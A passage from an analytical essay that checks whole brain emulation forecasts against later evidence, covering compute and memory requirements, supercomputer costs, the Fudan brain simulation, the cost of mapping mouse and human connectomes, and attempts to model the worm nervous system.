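Since each power of ten is one step, a requirement ten times too low makes the forecast only 3.7 or 6.4 years too early. The table contains two errors of this size. The listed factors for level 4 are 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. At level 5 the 1,000 operations are needed every millisecond, but the total counts them 10,000 times a second instead of 1,000, so it should be 10^21. Correcting both errors would move level 4 to about 2023 or 2049 and level 5 to about 2030 or 2061. Neither change would matter much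 to someone planning a research programme.

### How much computing a brain needs

Other estimates of the brain's computing power, collected in an appendix to the roadmap, range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Going from the lowest figure to the highest would take 59 years on the supercomputer trend and 102 years on the ordinary one.

The lowest estimates of the brain's computing power start from the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec took the computing a program needs to process images as the retina does, scaled it up to the size of the brain, and got about 10^14 operations a second. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, used a similar method and got between 10^12 and 10^14. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations a second, and got 2 × 10^16. The highest estimates include activity at the molecular level. The philosopher Paul Thagard arrived at 10^23 by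 arguing that individual proteins might compute, and the physicist Jack Tuszynski reached 10^28 by counting the states of microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

Moravec and Tuszynski were answering different questions. Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to do what the brain does by any method, while Tuszynski counted every part of the brain that might contribute to its computation. The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it must simulate, which nobody knows yet.

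The computing power needed to simulate even a single neuron depends on the model. In a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which the roadmap reproduces, the simplest spiking neuron model needs 5 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks ion channels, needs 1,200. Izhikevich's own model imitates most known firing patterns with 13, and Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that such shortcuts would cut the requirement a hundredfold. But according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond when run with time steps small enough to be accurate, which would cancel that reduction.

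Some of the spread in the estimates comes from calculation errors. Sandberg and Bostrom's own entry in the list, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, uses the number of operations needed to simulate one millisecond as the number for a whole second. The correct figure is a thousand times higher, close to the corrected figure for level 5.

Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" in 2025. Faster computers alone can't resolve this uncertainty. Researchers have to run models of the same brain at several levels of detail and see which behave like the animal. In his 2014 model, Sandberg works around the problem by treating hardware as one random variable among several.

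### What the machines cost

The supercomputer dates start in 2008 because in May of that year Roadrunner, an IBM machine, became the first to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s. The roadmap's column is headed $1 million, but the project cost about $120 million, according to *Roadrunner* (2008), a fact sheet from the machine's owner, Los Alamos National Laboratory. Sandberg and Bostrom knew roughly what the machine cost, since an appendix puts it at $100 million, but they left the price out of the table.

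So $1 million bought about a hundredth of a Roadrunner in 2008. At 3.7 years per tenfold increase, that hundredfold shortfall makes every date in the column 7.4 years too early, or 7.7 at the laboratory's price. Correcting it moves level 4 from 2019 to 2026 or 2027, and level 5 from 2033 to about 2041. The dates for ordinary computers don't have this error, because the price formula behind them does have $1 million buying 10^15 FLOP/s in about 2023.

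The growth rate was a bigger problem. El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, runs at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the typical price of such machines at $600 million. That is about $345 million for 10^18 FLOP/s. Set against the two trends, it looks like this:

| Basis | FLOP/s for $1 million in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer trend, as printed | 2 × 10^19 |
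| Supercomputer trend, with Roadrunner's price corrected | 2 × 10^17 |
| Ordinary computer trend | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| A machine like El Capitan | 3 × 10^15 |

The cautious trend was about right, if anything slightly pessimistic. From Roadrunner to El Capitan, computing per dollar grew about 340-fold in sixteen years, or tenfold every 6.3 years before adjusting for inflation. The 3.7-year figure came from a list of the world's 500 fastest computers, which records speed but not price. Those machines had been gaining speed partly by adding processors, which also added to their cost. At the observed rate, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2040.

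AI chips cost less per operation than supercomputers, but their operations are less precise. Supercomputer ratings count calculations on 64-bit numbers, whereas AI chips usually work with 16-bit numbers, which carry far fewer digits. At 16-bit precision, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a peak of over 10^20 FLOP/s, so about 1,000 would reach 10^18. Assuming a round price of $30,000 per chip, those 1,000 would cost $30 million, and the ten million chips needed for level 5's 10^22 FLOP/s would cost $300 billion.

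Low numerical precision may be enough for at least part of a brain simulation. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, stored the connection strengths of a small cortical model as 16-bit numbers and still got accurate output. Nobody has shown that 16 bits are enough for a simulation of a whole brain, or for one that learns through tiny changes to its synapses.

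A budget of $1 million was an odd choice for emulating a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend, which brings the level 4 date on the ordinary trend forward from 2042 to 2023. That was a good forecast, since the supercomputer El Capitan existed by 2024 and probably cost less than $1 billion.

### The Fudan simulation

The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons ran much slower than real time on such hardware. It used simple spiking neurons connected by 47.8 trillion synapses, and its speed depended on how often the neurons fired. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The usual figure of 1/120 of real speed is therefore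 the slowest case.

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the machine's peak as 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At the roadmap's rate of 10 operations per connection per millisecond, simulating 47.8 trillion synapses in real time takes about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If arithmetic were the only limit, the simulation should have run at about a quarter of real speed, but it was 17 to 31 times slower than this predicted speed. In the calculations the team timed, each chip worked at 2% of its peak or less.

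The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which they divided into cubes 3 millimetres across. The scan tracked the movement of water along nerve fibres to estimate how likely any two cubes were to be connected, but it didn't show which way signals travel. A program then chose the individual connections at random to match those probabilities. The model also left out the delays between neurons and the changes in synapses that underlie learning.

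To set the synapse strengths, Lu and colleagues first adjusted a smaller model of 200 million neurons until its simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the one from the scanner. They then drew values for the full model from the same distributions. At rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but the fitting had used that same signal, so a close match was expected. In a second test, the author rated pictures in the scanner and the team fitted only the region where visual signals enter the cortex, and the average correlation over the whole brain fell to 0.53.

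The second result is more informative because activity had to spread through the network without further correction. It suggests that a brain's large-scale layout accounts for some of its large-scale activity. It provides little information about individual neurons, because each cube of cortex contains more than 800,000 of them and the scanner measures only their combined effect on blood flow.

The number of neurons was a poor milestone even before the roadmap. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses, more than Fudan's total, on 27 processors. Instead of storing the connections, his program regenerated them each time they were used. Simulating one second of activity took fifty days. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this method was unsuited to emulation. A program can regenerate random wiring from a rule, but it has to store the wiring of a particular person's brain.

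### Memory and the links between chips

A simulation runs in steps, usually of 0.1 or 1 millisecond. In each step, every chip updates its own neurons, records which ones fired and sends that list to the other chips. Each chip then looks up the synapses those spikes reach and adds their strengths to the receiving neurons. Updating a simple neuron takes a handful of operations, but delivering its spike can require fetching thousands of entries from scattered places in memory, each used for only one addition. No chip can finish the step until it has received the spikes from the others.

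Schöfmann and colleagues tested how much of this waiting better hardware can remove. Their model represents a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. They ran it on four chips that keep memory beside each processing core, and it reached 22.7 times the speed of a living brain, a record for this standard test. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time. Using eight chips doubled the arithmetic available, but messages had farther to travel, and the simulation slowed to 15.6 times real speed at best.

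Memory that close to the processor is scarce, so the method would be very expensive for a whole brain. At four chips for 300 million synapses, a brain with 10^15 synapses would need about 13 million chips.

Hardware trends have made the problem worse. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. By the dating formula, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for arithmetic, ten for memory speed and fourteen for links. Forecasters who extrapolate arithmetic speed are therefore using the fastest of the three trends. If the task depends on the links, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast date by about fourteen years instead of four.

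Memory is a separate difficulty. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the 8,000 terabytes that the roadmap lists for level 4 would take 100,000 of them, although 1,000 could do the arithmetic. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would not be enough. Schons gives a lower figure of about 20,000 graphics processors for the simplest human model, which is still twenty times what the arithmetic requires. A model that runs at a hundredth of real speed needs a hundredth of the FLOP/s, but it needs the same amount of memory because it has just as many synapses to store.

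Fudan's machine had 224 terabytes of memory on its chips, less than 3% of the roadmap's figure. That is fewer than 5 bytes for each of the model's 47.8 trillion synapses, compared with the roadmap's 8. Lu and colleagues say that memory determined how many neurons each chip could hold. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, say that the Fudan model does not store individual synapses. This is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' 2023 paper, which describes tables with a source and a strength for each input.

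Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated some of this. They calculated that memory access times were taking nineteen years to improve tenfold, and they described communication between processors as a major bottleneck. But their tables cover only memory capacity and arithmetic speed, and they judged arithmetic speed the more serious problem of the two.

They may yet be right for detailed models. By the roadmap's figures, a level 5 model would need ten million H100s to do the arithmetic and only 125,000 to hold the data. The largest simulations with that kind of detail are still far from human size. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes a simulation of mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku with 9 million neurons, about a ten-thousandth of the human number. But moving data slows detailed models too. A 2020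 analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite found that memory speed and delays on the links were key limits for every type of neuron model it covered.

There are ways around the memory problem. An event-driven program calculates only when a spike arrives, instead of updating every synapse at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude and ease the traffic between chips, though the benefit shrinks in dense networks where many neurons fire at once. Golosio and colleagues found a more compact way to lay out the connections. They estimate that JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, could store 20 billion neurons, more than the human cortex contains, and every one of their 10^14 synapses. The estimate is for a randomly connected network and doesn't cover how fast it would run. The largest network they ran used 1,024 graphics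 processors.

### Enough computing and still no emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in the roadmap that the two things most likely to hold the field back were computing power for real-time simulation and funding for large automated scanning facilities. But in 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues ranked memory and the links between chips above arithmetic as the main hardware limits for mammal brains, and they considered the shortage of biological data more fundamental than either.

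The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Sandberg and Bostrom's statement begins with the condition "If WBE is pursued successfully", where WBE is whole brain emulation. Just before it, they list the research that success would require, including a way to infer from scans how neurons function. If that research had succeeded, computing might well have become the binding constraint, the last requirement to be met, which sets the date. The weakness was that the tables gave a year for the hardware but not for the research.

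Both reports also cover only the computing power needed to run a finished model. Somebody has to tune the model's parameters first, and the Fudan model had nearly 50 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues expected tuning to take a lot of computing power but found too little evidence to estimate how much. Their two sample models of a human brain also leave out long-term plasticity, so even on a big enough cluster, the simulated brain could not form new memories.

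Smaller animals give the clearest evidence that computing power did not determine when emulation would arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom believed that modest computer clusters in 2008 could already run a compartment model of a fruit fly's brain. They estimated that a mouse would need a thousandth of the computing power a human would, or 10^15 FLOP/s at level 4, which is roughly the rated speed of one H100. On their more cautious trend, $1 million would buy that much in 2023. If hardware had been the last requirement to be met, a fly emulation would have been possible around 2008 and a mouse emulation about fifteen years later. Nobody has built either, because nobody has measured enough about how the neurons in those brains behave.

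## The cost and speed of mapping brain wiring

An emulation has to follow a real brain's wiring, so finishing a mouse emulation requires a map of a mouse brain. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly brain several times but have not yet mapped the whole brain of any mammal. Since 2023, the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen about a hundredfold, and the forecast dates, unlike Markram's, have moved closer.

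### From tissue to wiring diagram

A laboratory first treats a dead brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place and stop it from decaying. Machines can then take years to slice and photograph the tissue.

Light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and many parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller than that, so most laboratories use electron microscopes. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to image tissue with them. In the first, a machine cuts the tissue into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair and collects them on a tape, and the microscope then photographs them. In the second, the microscope scans the top of a solid block of tissue, a machine shaves off that layer, and the microscope scans the surface underneath. The layers must be thin, or each fibre would blur into the ones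 above and below it.

Each point in the finished three-dimensional image is about 10 nanometres across, so a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 points. A mouse's brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so its image would take up 500 petabytes at one byte per point. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives twice as much for a mouse, and at least 2 million petabytes for a human. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), an article for the non-profit E11 Bio, puts the cost of keeping one mouse's raw images in the cloud at more than $1 billion. A mouse project would have to compress its images as they arrived. The best recent methods shrink them up to 128-fold.

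Software then lines up the images and traces the neurons. One of Google's programs, a flood-filling network, starts from a single point and spreads outward, adding every point it classifies as part of the same cell. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes the two mistakes that such programs make. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so the wiring diagram loses some of its connections. A merge error joins pieces of two different neurons, so connections are assigned to the wrong cell.

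Proofreaders look for these errors by hand. Schons says a fruit fly neuron takes them 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

Even a "complete" map of a brain's wiring can leave small fragments unattached, because people have limited time to correct it. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how professional proofreaders and volunteers corrected a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. They started from the cell nuclei and worked outward, then followed the sensory fibres that enter through the nerves. Among the fragments left over in the central brain and nerve cord, they sensibly concentrated on those with more than 100 output synapses, taking the largest first.

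### What researchers have mapped

| Year | Tissue | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 | Traced by hand |
| 2020 | Fruit fly, half of a female's brain | 25,000 | Done |
| 2024 | Fruit fly, a female's whole brain | About 140,000 | Done |
| 2024 | Human, 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | About 16,000 | 104 neurons finished |
| 2025 | Mouse, 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | About 120,000 | A small fraction finished |
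| 2025 | Fruit fly, a male's brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | Done |
| 2026 | Zebrafish larva, whole brain | About 140,000 | Under way |

Mapping the worm's wiring took ten years according to Jain and Lichtman, and sixteen according to Januszewski and Rieger. By 2021 researchers had mapped eight more worms in two years. The male fly map may be dated 2025 or 2026, because the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia announced it in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) and the journal *Cell* published it in September 2026. The map contains 125 million synapses and came out of a ten-year partnership with Google.

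The zebrafish will be the first vertebrate to have a proofread map of its whole brain. The map comes from a six-day-old larva, whose neural activity researchers recorded before they preserved and sliced it. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* puts the proofreading at about 35 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is half an hour per neuron, about the same as for a fly.

The mouse sample comes from the part of the cortex that handles vision. The team showed the living mouse short video clips and recorded its neurons, then mapped the same tissue and found more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). The work took more than seven years and more than 150 scientists, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made 1,046,656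 corrections by September 2024, but cautions that some cells are much more complete than others. Different groups had corrected the neurons that their own studies needed.

The human sample, from the temporal lobe, was about 3 millimetres wide and so thin that its volume was roughly one cubic millimetre. It contained some unexpected features, including knotted axons.

Published figures for how much of a brain these samples cover disagree, but the share is easy to work out:

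share = volume mapped / volume of the whole brain

The mouse sample is 1/500 of the brain by volume, or 0.2%. By neuron count, it is 120,000 out of 70 million, or 0.17%. A human brain is about 1.4 litres, or 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so the human sample is 0.00007% of it, which Jain and Lichtman fairly round to "one-millionth". The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 0.00007% in its text but 0.000001% in a table, which is seventy times too small. Someone may have written one-millionth as the decimal 0.000001 and added a percent sign.

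A mouse connectome has to come from one whole brain, not five hundred cubes from different mice, because axons run long distances and extend beyond any cube of this size. The software has to follow each axon across the whole volume without losing track of it.

### The 2023 estimate for a mouse

The most thorough estimate for a whole mouse brain comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity. It recommended aiming for a map within ten to fifteen years, or by 2033 to 2038. With the technology of the time, proofreading alone would have taken about 100,000 person-years.

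Schons and Payne give the costs from the full study. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes running continuously for about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Aligning the images and tracing the neurons would cost $400 million a year for two years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project might take seventeen years.

If proofreading takes 100,000 person-years, the estimated cost of $7 billion to $21 billion comes to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. The amount of work is at least as uncertain as the pay. For a mouse brain's 70 million neurons, 100,000 person-years allows only about three hours per neuron. At Schons's figure of 40 hours per neuron, proofreading would take 1.4 million person-years, and at his figure of $1,000 per rodent neuron, it would cost $70 billion. Part of the gap may be due to the cerebellum, which contains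 more than half of a mouse's neurons, most of them small cells that should be quicker to check. Cost estimates for proofreading, the most expensive step, differed by a factor of three to ten even before accounting for the new methods.

### Swelling the tissue

Since 2015, expansion microscopy has let laboratories use light microscopes for this work again. They soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then make it swell. Schons describes a twentyfold expansion, which moves details 10 nanometres apart to 200 nanometres apart, just far enough for a light microscope to separate them. If the tissue swells twentyfold in every direction, its volume grows 8,000-fold, and a half-millilitre mouse brain becomes four litres of gel.

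Payne thinks this kind of imaging can match the speed and resolution of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. It also lets staff stain particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, in different colours. Electron microscope images are grey and contain little of this information, which modellers need to work out how a neuron behaves.

So far, some groups have traced every neuron in small pieces of expanded mouse cortex. Others have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than an electron microscope could, but at too low a resolution for a connectome. Mapping a mouse connectome requires imaging the whole brain that quickly and in enough detail to trace every neuron.

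### Barcodes for neurons

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, gives each neuron a label that software can read anywhere along its length. Researchers genetically alter the cells so that each makes a random combination of marker proteins, then expand the tissue and stain for one protein after another. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if there is a gap between them, but the software should not join fragments whose combinations differ.

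E11's pilot study, in a mouse's hippocampus, used 18 proteins. Each is either present or absent, which allows 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. With N neurons and k proteins, and assuming every combination is equally likely, the average number of other neurons that share a given neuron's barcode is:

(N − 1) / 2^k

The 120,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would average about 0.46 per barcode, so more than a third of them would share a barcode with at least one other. In a whole mouse brain, the average would be about 267, and getting it below 0.01 would take 33 proteins. The software may manage with fewer because it can also use position and shape to tell neurons apart. But some protein combinations will be more common than others, which makes shared barcodes more likely, and Payne accepts that the method needs millions or billions of combinations to label every cell uniquely.

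### Better tracing software

Google's PATHFINDER takes the other approach and extracts more information from ordinary grey images. It first finds fragments of neurons, then tries possible ways to join them. A neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons scores how much each result looks like a real cell, and the program rejects implausible ones. In a test on mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best earlier software. Its developers calculated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates implied.

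Two other published figures suggest how much human work would remain. Januszewski and Rieger cut PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% by adding computer-generated neurons to its training data. They say this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, the total is 157 / 0.044, or about 3,600 person-years. Schons gives PATHFINDER's proofreading rate as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years.

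| Basis | Person-years to proofread a mouse |
|---|---|
| Schons's 40 hours per neuron | 1,400,000 |
| Wellcome, 2023 | About 100,000 |
| PATHFINDER, from the saving of 157 person-years | 3,600 |
| PATHFINDER, from the hourly rate | 3,700 |

The two PATHFINDER results agree well, though both probably come from the same measurements at Google. They are about 27 times lower than Wellcome's figure, not 84 times. To get 84, the developers must have started from an estimate of roughly 300,000 person-years, three times Wellcome's.

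### The $100 million mouse

In December 2024, Payne predicted that a whole mouse connectome would be mapped within five years at a hundredth of the cost. The steps in the Wellcome study add up to $8 billion to $22 billion, so a hundredth would be $80 million to $220 million. Schons's figure of $100 million, also over about five years, falls within that range. But later in the same essay, he puts the first mouse in the "low hundreds of millions" and each one after it in the tens of millions. Payne thinks later maps might cost as little as $10 million.

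Payne's claims about the separate steps can be used to check the total. Imaging at a tenth of Wellcome's cost would come to about $30 million. He expects the tracing software to be 10 to 100 times cheaper to run, which cuts its cost from $800 million to between $8 million and $80 million. Together, the two steps would cost $38 million to $110 million before proofreading. At Wellcome's implied rates of pay, PATHFINDER's remaining 3,600 person-years of proofreading would add $250 million to $760 million.

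Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million therefore requires eliminating most of the proofreading that remains after PATHFINDER. Barcodes, better software, or a combination of the two might achieve this. Schons acknowledges that his figures depend on proofreading being "basically automated" in the coming years.

Payne has an obvious interest in the answer because E11 developed PRISM, and the article with the forecast also includes a call for partners. Schons is recommending a large investment in the field, and the 2025 report he led lists Payne among the experts it drew on, so the two estimates aren't fully independent. Google has an interest in making PATHFINDER look good, yet Januszewski and Rieger wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing whole mammal brains "remains far out of reach". Their caution deserves weight because they know the software as well as anyone.

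### What a neuron costs

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, 140,000 neurons would cost $14 million, which is roughly consistent with Schons's statement that the zebrafish project has spent more than $10 million since 2019.

That is a 165-fold fall in 39 years, or tenfold every 17.6 years. Supercomputing became ten times cheaper every 6.3 years between Roadrunner and El Capitan, so by this measure mapping has improved much more slowly than computing. The comparison slightly understates progress in mapping, because a fish's neurons are more complex than a worm's and the later projects were therefore harder.

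Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the cost of a brain:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| 1 cent | $700,000 | $860 million |

For a human map to cost around $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, ten thousand times lower than the price for the zebrafish. At the historical rate of decline, that would take seventy years, until the mid-2090s. If Payne and Schons are right about the mouse, the price per rodent neuron is about to fall from $1,000 or more to between $1 and $3 in about five years, much faster than it ever has.

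The number of neurons also understates how hard it is to map a human brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but 2,800 times the volume, and microscopes have to photograph all of it. If imaging a mouse brain costs $30 million, imaging a human brain at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost $84 billion.

Schons multiplies his mouse figures by a thousand and estimates that, at current equipment prices, the first human map would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. But he also expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions in total by the late 2040s. Both estimates can be right only if mapping becomes considerably cheaper by then.

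### Forecasts and progress by 2026

| Who | Published | Forecast or goal | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 2023 | Whole mouse | 2033 to 2038 | Not yet due |
| NIH, Harvard project | 2023 | 10 cubic millimetres of mouse | August 2028 | Not yet due |
| NIH, via Schons | 2023 | Infrastructure for a whole mouse map | 2033 | Not yet due |
| Payne | 2024 | Whole mouse | December 2029 | Not yet due |
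| Schons | 2026 | Whole mouse, if funded | About 2031 | Not yet due |
| Schons | 2026 | Full zebrafish map | 2026 | Draft only in September |
| Janelia | 2026 | Draft zebrafish map | End of July 2026 | Out by early September |

None of the mouse dates in the table has arrived, so we can't yet judge how well these forecasters predict the mapping of mammal brains. The zebrafish is a small test, and the forecasts for it have been fairly accurate. Janelia promised a draft, and in September Januszewski and Jain reported that the team had released one. They still described the fully proofread map as upcoming, so the complete version that Schons expected in 2026 will probably be late, though perhaps not by much.

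The dates given for mapping a mouse brain's wiring moved from the 2030s to 2029 and then to about 2031, but they come from different sources, so they don't show how quickly any one forecast slipped. Wellcome was setting a goal for electron microscopy, while Payne was predicting what his own organisation's method could do.

Current mouse projects cover much less than a whole brain. Through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) aims eventually to produce a complete map of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain. At Harvard, Lichtman leads a project in the programme that will image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, including the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* describes the project as a test of methods that could scale to a whole mouse brain. Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections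 in mouse and macaque* describes a second NIH-funded project of the same size. Each volume is 2% of a mouse brain, although Schons gives the programme's target for 2028 as a thirtieth. Google said in April 2026 that it had recently started mapping a small section of mouse brain.

Janelia, one of the leading institutions in the field, is closing its rodent laboratories over three years and turning to *Danionella*, a transparent fish whose whole brain researchers can watch at work (McMurray 2026, *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*). The decision concerns recording from living animals more than mapping dead ones, so it doesn't count against the mouse forecasts directly. But a mouse map will be most useful to modellers if they also have recordings from mice, and Janelia is moving away from that work.

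E11's forecast is the easiest to check before its due date, because Payne also gave a schedule. He planned for PRISM to image about ten times as much volume each year as the year before. On that schedule, E11 would need to image about half a cubic millimetre by December 2026 and 5 cubic millimetres by December 2027 to reach 500 cubic millimetres by December 2029.

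## Turning a wiring map into a working brain model

If E11 keeps to its schedule, a laboratory could have a complete map of a mouse brain in December 2029. To turn that map into a model that behaves like a mouse, researchers would still have to work out what each neuron does with the signals it receives (the structure-to-function step). Worm researchers reached this step in 1986 and have not finished it.

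### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome doesn't include the strength of each synapse, and sometimes it also lacks the sign, which is whether the synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Researchers can usually infer the sign if they know which chemical a neuron releases, and for the fruit fly, software can now predict that chemical from electron microscope images.

Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through the cell membrane. A neuron's mix of channels helps determine whether it fires once, in bursts or steadily, but electron microscope images show very little about that mix.

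Some signals bypass the wiring. Neuromodulators are chemicals that can spread beyond a single synapse and change the responses of many neurons, for example when an animal is hungry. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of these chemicals, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The report also describes an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring would predict, partly because neurons also signalled outside their synapses.

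An imaginary circuit of three neurons shows why the missing numbers matter. Neuron A senses something, neuron C moves a muscle, and neuron B sits between them. The map lists ten synapses from A to B, ten from A to C and ten from B to C. Suppose B's activity always equals A's, and C adds up its inputs:

C = 10 × s_AC × A + 10 × s_BC × B

Here s_AC and s_BC are the strengths of a single synapse from A to C and from B to C. A negative strength means that the synapse holds C back, and C's activity can't fall below zero. With A at 1, four models with identical wiring give these results:

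| Model | s_AC | s_BC | C's activity | C's activity with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The muscle gets a strong signal in model 1 and none in model 2. If a researcher measured C's activity in the living animal and found 0.5, that would rule out both. Even a perfect recording of all three neurons at every level of A couldn't tell model 3 from model 4, because B always rises and falls with A. The researcher would have to interfere, for example by silencing B, which doubles C's activity in model 3 and cuts it by more than half in model 4.

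Researchers can do this in living animals with optogenetics, which means giving neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light switches them on or off. The difficulty is that a fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs. The connectome shows that only about 0.01% of those pairs have synapses between them. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a proposal by Pospisil and colleagues to measure only these connected pairs, of which there are about two million. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and the worm experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

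### The worm

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. The worm was the obvious candidate, since its wiring map was already 22 years old. In 2011, Kaufman, who posts as jefftk, expected someone to upload a worm by around 2021.

In 2014 jefftk described a test for a working model of a worm's brain. An experimenter trains two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scans and simulates both. If the simulated worms respond as the originals did, the scans have captured what the worms learned. The simulated worms should also be able to learn something similar. No worm model has come close to passing this test.

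Copying what one worm has learned would require a map of that worm's own brain. The 1986 map could not have served this purpose because researchers assembled it from parts of five animals, and later comparisons suggest that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Laboratories have since mapped the brains of about ten individual worms, so the lack of individual maps is no longer the main obstacle.

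OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, tried to model the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. Researchers had measured only a small subset of those channels directly, so the project filled the gaps with values from related channels in other animals. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches or smells. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) attributes the project's slow progress over the past decade to a lack of data.

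BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closed that loop. Its virtual worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it. The model divides 136 neurons into small compartments with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of those neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, and grouped the rest by function and borrowed parameters for them. They used an optimisation program to set synaptic properties that made the network's activity resemble recordings, without holding the synapses strictly to known neurotransmitters.

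BAAIWorm's neural activity moderately resembles that of real worms. The team compared how strongly each pair of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in real worms, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28. Even a good match would not have proved the synapses right, as the three-neuron circuit shows. The model also covers less than half of the worm's neurons, includes no neuropeptides and cannot learn.

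Nobody has recorded a worm's whole nervous system, which would give models better data to fit. Schons says the most anyone has recorded is about half the neurons in worms held still, and less than a third in worms that can move freely. The second figure looks too low, because the report he led describes recordings of about 150 neurons, half the total, in some 60 freely moving worms. Each session lasted 16 minutes and captured 1.7 images a second, which is too slow to show fast changes.

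### Hard or neglected?

The simplest explanation for the delay is that the problem is hard. Even an animal with 300 neurons depends on chemistry that its wiring diagram doesn't show. Most of those neurons also don't fire spikes. Their voltage varies smoothly, so modellers can't reduce them to on-off units.

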